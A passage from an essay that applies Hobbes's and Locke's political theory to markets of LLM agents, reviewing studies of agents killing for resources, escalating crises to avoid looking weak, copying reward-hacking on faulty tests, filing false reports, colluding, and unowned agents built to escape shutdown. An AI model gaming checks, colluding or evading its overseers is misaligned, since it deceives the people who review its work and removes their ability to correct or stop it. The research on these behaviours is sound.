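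Anchor is close to a dominator, but its owner's instructions made it that way. An agent in the same role committed no crimes in the original Claude town and three when run on Gemini in the mixed town, so the effect of such instructions depends on the model. An owner in the purchasing market could create an agent like Anchor with a sentence about being tough on competitors, and might get very different behaviour after switching models.

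The other nine agents are a better test of diffidence than Anchor. In five runs without enforcement, they committed 39 crimes in total, while Anchor committed 152. If Hobbes is right, living beside an unrestrained aggressor should have driven many of them to strike first, but most apparently did not. However, the runs lasted only three simulated days, and most of the crimes were intimidation, the mildest kind. Because the agents faced mostly threats and could not be killed, they had little reason to strike first.

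### Killing for the last of the food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents kill one another in a version of Sugarscape, a classic computer model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and one that kills another takes the victim's energy. The prompt describes these rules but gives the agents no goal.

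In the harshest test, two agents stand next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Killing the other agent can at best double the killer's remaining time.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials in which it shared energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% |
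| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |

The smaller versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also never attacked. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

This is almost exactly Eggers's case of two starving people with one meal. By his argument both should fight, but five of the eight models did not. The first step of the argument does not hold for an agent that would rather die than kill, or that does not act to prevent its own death.

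The attacks that did happen fit competition better than diffidence. In one example, an agent attacked another for its energy, after noting that the other had not answered its message and apologising. Another agent had already been attacked when it decided to strike, so it was defending itself as well as seeking energy. Neither example shows an agent that had enough to live on but attacked because it feared what the other might do.

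Masumori and Ikegami interpret the results as signs of a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. Two of their other results suggest that this instinct is less steady than the fear of death in Hobbes's people, and that its strength depends on the wording and the task. Adding a sentence that called the situation a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. In a separate test, they told agents to fetch a treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison. GPT-4o usually refused to cross. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed every time, even though it had killed for energy in half of the earlier trials.

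Agents can also fight over goals when their survival is not at stake. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic in which Claude agents with incompatible goals escalated to sabotage. How these conflicts ended depended strongly on the generation of Claude. This is also competition, and it is closer to the case of three factories that all need the last 400 valves.

### Looking weak in a crisis

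Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulates nuclear crises in which LLMs play rival powers and choose how far to escalate. It suggests that an LLM can give weight to reputation for strategic reasons, so Hobbes's third cause, glory, may apply to some AI agents even though it seemed a poor fit for a purchasing program.

In one match, Claude plays a great power in decline. It reasons that it "cannot afford to appear weak in the face of nuclear pressure", because weakness would invite challenges from around the world, and it escalates. Hobbes describes the same motive when he explains that people punish contempt to teach onlookers a lesson. Claude can follow this reasoning without feeling insulted, as long as it expects others to treat it according to how it responds.

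The games also show why such an agent might be hard to replace with a gentler one. GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended scenarios and tended to lose because its opponents were more willing to escalate. Payne concludes that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, as long as it keeps the escalation under control. The same logic applies in the game of chicken, where the driver who seems less likely to swerve usually gets his way.

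These games isolate concern for reputation better than the towns do, because the models explain their choices in terms of reputation and no tool rewards them for hitting another agent. But the models were acting as states in a nuclear crisis, and their training data contain much writing about how states behave in one. The same model might not reason this way in a dispute over a place in a queue.

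### Cheating that spreads without an attack

A population can also stop following its rules without any robbery or threats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among coding agents, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that simply returned the answer the test expected. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code and fail the test.

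When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after its first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

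The pattern looks like the unravelling in Schaefer and Sohn's model, but the cause is different. Their agents defect because they expect others to cheat them. In Vaid's experiments, a teammate's cheating doesn't harm the other agents, and they have nothing to fight over, but they copy it. None of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel explains this.

The agents were not really in a state of nature either, because an automatic check decided which work to accept from all of them. The agents seem to have taken its decisions as permission to cheat. Merely telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated when they had an empty record and no such message. Permission cannot be the whole explanation, because when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Agents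 can still learn from a rejected cheat how to get past the faulty test.

A purchasing agent could also copy a trick. If the shared log shows that another buyer got round the limit on reservations and the warehouse filled the order, the agent might do the same without treating other buyers as a threat. Unlike the coding cheats, this trick would leave other buyers short, giving them a reason to retaliate or to reserve early themselves. Imitation could start a quarrel that competition and diffidence keep going.

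Cheating does not always spread. In 84 trials, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. In the large networks, cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### The missing test of fear

Diffidence is the most important part of Hobbes's argument, since it turns modest people into attackers, but none of these simulations isolates it. A test would need agents that have enough to live on, can permanently disable one another, do not know one another's motives and are not prompted to be suspicious. Researchers could then let only some pairs read each other's instructions. If the pairs without access attacked more often, fear of unknown motives would explain the difference.

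The closest case so far is a longer run by Masumori and Ikegami, in which up to 60 agents lived for 1,000 steps on a grid with food and could kill one another at any time. Agents running on GPT-4o shared a lot of energy but occasionally killed one another. Those running on Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, while those running on GPT-4.1-mini did not. Some of the attackers may have feared their neighbours, but every victim also carried energy worth taking, so they could equally have attacked to get it.

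## What kind of enforcement do populations of agents need?

Enough LLM agents have robbed, cheated or overused a shared resource that a market of agents will probably need some enforcement, although nobody has shown that fear drives agents to attack. Hobbes thought only enforcement by an absolute sovereign would work.

### One sovereign or many judges

Hobbes's sovereign can be a person or an assembly, but it must hold all the powers of government. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* he argues that each power is useless without the others. A judge needs soldiers to carry out judgments, and whoever commands the soldiers needs money to pay them. If different people hold these powers, any of them can block the rest, and in the end they fight. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared sovereignty. He also argued that anyone who can limit a sovereign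 must have greater power, and is therefore the real sovereign.

The usual reply is that many states have divided these powers for centuries without a civil war. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives a deeper one. Locke's state of nature has a moral law, and everyone in it may punish anyone who breaks it. But people are biased judges in their own disputes, so government exists mainly to supply a known law, an impartial judge and enough force to back the judge's decisions. Locke compared submitting to an absolute ruler for safety to guarding against polecats and foxes by letting lions eat you.

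*Locke's state of nature and its epistemic deficit* (Chung, 2022) uses game theory to examine Locke's account. Scholars usually say that war in Locke's state of nature has three causes: there is no common judge, people disagree about the moral law, and they favour themselves. Chung argues that these three together do not guarantee war, and that people must also lack knowledge. They may assign different probabilities to the same events, or be unsure whether others are willing to use force to uphold the moral law. Chung concludes that there is a case for an "ultra-ultra-minimal state" that only solves such problems of knowledge.

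For the purchasing agents, this state might be an office that finds out who shipped what and publishes its findings. The agents would then decide whom to avoid. The office could supply the common knowledge that reputation seems to need, but it could not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

Locke's arrangement also depends on someone being willing to punish. In an invented example, each of *n* agents will later lose 2 to a cheat unless at least one of them punishes it, and any agent that punishes loses 1. Every agent would rather punish than let the cheat carry on, but would most like another agent to do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all the agents use the same strategy, each must be indifferent between punishing and waiting, so the chance that none of the others punishes must be one half. With two agents, each punishes half the time, and the cheat escapes 25%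 of the time. With 300 agents, each punishes only about 0.2% of the time, and the cheat escapes about 50% of the time.

### The authority that already exists

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Ben Bariach and Harry Law warn of a "digital state of nature", in which well-intentioned agents cannot rely on others to follow reasonable norms. But today's agents run on computers that somebody can switch off, and their owners are subject to the law. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt expects advanced agents to become subjects of the law in practice and to use contracts and courts. *Law-Following AI* proposes that developers build agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal orders, so that the law would constrain the agents through their design.

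Several bodies already have some power over agents, but each power has gaps.

| Who has the power | What they can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Make owners pay for harm | The owner is abroad or unknown, or the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit |
| The marketplace | Close accounts and cancel orders | The agent opens a new account or does the harm elsewhere |
| The model's provider | Cut off every agent that uses its service | The owner runs a downloaded model |
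| The cloud company | Shut down the agent's computers | Copies run on another company's computers |

A provider that cuts off an agent can stop it more completely than Hobbes's sovereign could stop a rebel, but it can do this only to its own customers. If the purchasing agents use models from five providers, no single provider can cut them all off. The warehouse is better placed to enforce rules because every agent needs its stock.

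People also enforce rules slowly. An agent could flood the ordering system for ten minutes and finish before anyone reads the first complaint. Only automatic measures, such as a cap on orders from new accounts, are fast enough to prevent the harm.

Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* describes agents that would escape most of this authority. They would pay for their own computing, combine models from different providers and spread across dozens of cloud companies, which would make them extremely hard to dismantle. The essay mentions meetings with people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release such agents. This is weak evidence of how many there will be, but even a few could do serious damage in a market where one betrayal is ruinous.

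The threat of a shutdown may also deter less than it seems to. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system has little more to lose by breaking the rules if it expects people to switch it off anyway. They are writing about future systems whose goals conflict with people's, but for any agent, the threat works only if good behaviour makes a shutdown less likely.

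### Sovereigns and leaders chosen by vote

*Escaping the State of Nature* is an early test of Hobbes's remedy. In it, four learning programs stopped invading one another once they could vote for a sovereign. But the paper hardly tests enforcement, because the sovereign never had to punish an invader. The only new penalty, a loss of 10 points, fell on programs that had voted for the sovereign when the vote failed. It represented the danger of disarming alone.

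Long compared these programs with ordinary learners, which could also vote and receive the sovereign's bonus. But his code did not let the ordinary learners learn from the bonus, so they had little chance to discover that deferring benefited them. He ran each version only three times. The sovereign was also a rule of the game rather than a player, so it could not make mistakes or favour anyone. Long suggested making it a separate agent and testing how badly it could enforce the rules before cooperation broke down.

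In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested leaders that can do harm. Eight agents shared a fishery for up to six rounds. After each harvest, the remaining fish multiplied by a random factor between one and three, up to a limit, and the run ended if the group had taken nearly all the fish. In the runs with elections, four candidates proposed policies each round and the other agents voted. The candidates' prompts gave them characters ranging from altruists to competitors who wanted to do well at the group's expense.

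Across 640 runs with three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without a leader, and their fisheries lasted 128.6% longer. The table shows the averages for GPT-4o when the prompt asked agents to be truthful.

| Leader | Total catch | Rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, group-minded | 221 | 5.8 |

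The best permanent leader did better than elections, but the worst did slightly worse than no leader at all, which supports Locke's remark about lions. The competitive leader took about 35 fish a round, when the fishery could typically sustain about six per agent. Voters rarely supported competitive candidates, so elections protected the population from a bad leader. Elections yielded fewer fish than a good permanent leader did, but a population cannot always tell in advance whether a permanent leader will be good.

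These leaders could not punish anyone. Each agent chose its own catch in private, and the leader could only propose a plan, see what everyone had taken and report on it, truthfully or not. So the benefit came from shared plans and information, which is closer to Chung's minimal state than to Hobbes's sovereign who punishes. Some of it may also have come from the candidates, because every group with elections had at least one member instructed to care about the group, while the leaderless groups contained only neutral agents.

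### Punishment by other agents

LLM agents do not seem to propose Locke's solution on their own. *Internal vs. External* (2026) let agents deliberate about rules in 30 runs across three environments. The agents proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the system to impose, and never proposed that a member should accept a loss to punish another member.

Letting agents punish each other often helps less than letting people do so. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish lowered agents' final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. In the original experiment, it raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens. The agents did not retaliate, since the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it punished in the next. This makes feuds less likely, but it also gives agents one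 less reason to fear each other.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews two earlier experiments in which the results depended on the model and the prompt. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. In the other, researchers told agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished those who punished cheating, apparently because they saw the punishers as the ones disturbing the peace.

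*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared two other ways of keeping a group together, learning from how well peers were doing and voting on a shared norm. Agents shared a renewable resource for up to 50 rounds and were not told how their actions affected their payoffs. They could also give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. Groups with neither learning nor voting lasted 16 rounds on average, those with only learning lasted 18, and those with only voting lasted 27.

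So agreeing on a rule seems to matter more than copying successful neighbours, although it did little for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted only 17 rounds with the vote alone. The study provides less evidence about punishment. Gupta and colleagues showed that cooperation collapses faster after punishment stops, but they switched punishment off only for simple rule-based agents, not for the LLM agents.

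*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gave peers a smaller role. Agents could report violations, but the platform decided whether to remove the accused permanently. Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents had prompts telling them to win at all costs. Others used a model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the task.

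In the simplest version, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. Bad agents used this to get rid of competitors. In two of the three environments, social media marketing and a contest between chatbots, populations with specially trained bad agents lost good members nearly as fast as bad ones. In the third, a fishery, the trained bad agents mostly filed accurate reports, because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for everyone else. But when the fishery's bad agents were prompted to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the population within three rounds.

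A false report in this system is a first strike, since it permanently disables a rival and the attacker loses nothing. The motive was more often gain than fear, so these attacks fit Hobbes's category of competition better than diffidence. They also show that a common power can make war easier if anyone can direct it against a rival.

Ye and Steinhardt then looked for a way to make false reports less effective. A small model checks each accusation, and each agent has a reliability score that determines how much its future reports count. If an agent has filed *v* true reports and *f* false ones, its score is

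(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. The constant *k* makes a false report count more than a true one, and the sum makes each false report count more than the last. Suppose an agent files ten true reports and ten false ones. If both kinds counted equally, its score would be 12/23, or 0.52, so it could keep mixing lies with the truth. With *k* = 3 and the rising penalty, its score is 12/178, or 0.07, and its reports carry about a tenth of the weight of a newcomer's.

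This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent. A harsher rule, which removed any agent whose report failed the check, did best in several combinations, but it did worse than chance in one because it also removed honest agents that had made mistakes. So a marketplace that does not know what kind of bad agents it will face has good reason to prefer the milder method.

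Peers supply evidence in this system, but the platform still judges and punishes, so the system is closer to Locke's government than to his state of nature. The checking model is also a weak point, because Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive it.

### When good behaviour is not a norm

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) warns that reliable behaviour does not show that agents have a norm. Agents that all contribute may be copying one another or hoping for better treatment later. A norm also requires shared expectations about what others do and what everyone ought to do. This matters for enforcement because owners may be tempted to stop enforcing a rule once their agents follow it reliably.

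Muralidharan and colleagues tested this by having 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. After each round, they privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. The agents' answers grew more alike over time, but they agreed less about what was acceptable than about what was typical. When an agent contributed less than it considered acceptable, it usually gave more in the next round. One would expect this behavior if the agents had a norm, but it was not clearly present with GPT-4o-mini, one of the four small models in the study.

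Asking the questions also raised contributions in all four models, by between 0.58 and 1.39 on a scale of 0 to 10, while letting agents choose their partners or talk before contributing did not consistently raise them. A marketplace could use this with little effort by asking agents what conduct is acceptable before they deal. But the owner of a peaceful market still does not know whether it would stay peaceful if new agents joined or a new temptation arose.

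### Rules that agents write themselves

Agents could also make their own laws and have software enforce them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm had five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed seven fish a round. The agents could write laws as short programs, test them on a copy of the fishery and vote on them. A law that passed ran automatically in every later round. It could limit catches, impose fines, share out savings or expel a member.

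Rehm used eight models and ran each condition 40 times. In the scarce fishery, the lake could eventually supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. A run succeeded if it reached the end and nobody starved, even if the agents had expelled someone.

| Fish supply | Who makes the laws | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | Nobody | 52.5% |
| Ample | The majority | 75.0% |
| Scarce | Nobody | 0% |
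| Scarce | The majority | 2.5% |
| Scarce | One agent alone | 15.0% |
| Scarce | The majority, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Scarce | The majority, with a full treasury | 27.5% |

Self-government seemed to help when there was enough for everyone, though the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. It hardly helped under scarcity. The agents often proposed expelling members but almost always voted the proposals down. Most of these proposals would have expelled two or more members, though expelling one would have been enough if the lake was full.

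Single rulers avoided this deadlock, as Hobbes would expect, and every expulsion they proposed took effect. But they succeeded in only 15% of runs, and the difference from majority rule could be due to chance. They also passed fewer laws, so they may have failed through inactivity rather than bad judgment.

The treasury helped more than the dictator did. Agents used it to feed those who fell short, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members. As in Eggers's fights over vital goods, the main problem was the shortage. A shared reserve may help the factories that all need the last 400 valves more than a stronger judge would.

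Rehm also found a way to abuse rules that agents make for themselves. He put versions of the same law to a vote, changing only when an expulsion would take effect. Votes in favour rose from 8%, when the preview named the agent that the law would expel at once, to 55%, when the expulsion came later and the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap, even though most mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes.

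A purchasing agent could exploit this by proposing to suspend any buyer whose orders fall below some level next quarter, when it already knows which competitor's orders will. Naming the future victim in the proposal reduced support to 33%, so a marketplace could require every proposal to list the accounts it would probably affect. Requiring fair procedure may protect agents better than appealing to voters' sympathy. Telling voters that an expulsion required evidence and a prior warning cut support for expelling a peer by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the peer would not survive cut it by only 10 points.

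### When agents cooperate too well

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways populations of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The paper also describes seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including hidden information, competitive pressures that select for bad dispositions, and the difficulty of making believable commitments. Hobbes's argument is mainly about conflict, but he was also wary of collusion and regarded most private leagues among a sovereign's subjects as conspiracies.

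Collusion can have the same payoffs as the parts swap without the key. If A and B are the only buyers of a supplier's surplus, cooperating means keeping bids low, and defecting means outbidding the other buyer. Repeated dealings, readable code and contracts can all keep the two buyers cooperating at the supplier's expense, and an enforcer that fined every defector would be enforcing a cartel.

Enforcement that only the agents control is therefore not enough, however well it keeps the peace among them. The supplier has no vote in the buyers' assembly and is not part of their reputation system. Someone accountable to outsiders has to decide which agreements the agents may enforce.

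An AI overseer may not be enough, because it could also collude. Hammond and colleagues list this as a risk of relying on AI systems to check one another. They also warn that aligning each agent with its owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge. Their suggestions include limiting agents' ability to make commitments, monitoring agents in ways that protect privacy, and making someone liable for the harm that groups of agents cause.

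### Property and contracts in place of a sovereign

Salib and Goldstein offer an alternative to a single strong enforcer. They analyse a conflict in which people and advanced AI systems each do best, under present law, by permanently disabling the other. A legal right not to be switched off would not solve this, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable. The right would also help one side only at the other's expense.

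Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then make billions of small trades that leave both sides better off. After enough trade, the future gains from peace would be worth more than anything either side could win by attacking. Courts would have to enforce only the small trades. Salib and Goldstein accept that no court could enforce a treaty in which the two sides promise not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

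The same reasoning applies in part to agents dealing with one another. Agents that expect to deal with each other again have a reason to cooperate, and courts make each deal safer. Property would also give an agent something to lose that a backup cannot restore. But the courts are still a common power, though a narrow one, and trade protects an agent only while others gain more from trading with it than from attacking it.

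The proposal would change little for ordinary purchasing agents, because their owners can already own property, sign contracts and go to court. It would matter most for agents without an owner, like those in *On the Loose*, which nobody can sue at present. Legal rights could give such agents a reason to follow the rules, but would also make it easier for them to survive without any person being responsible for them.
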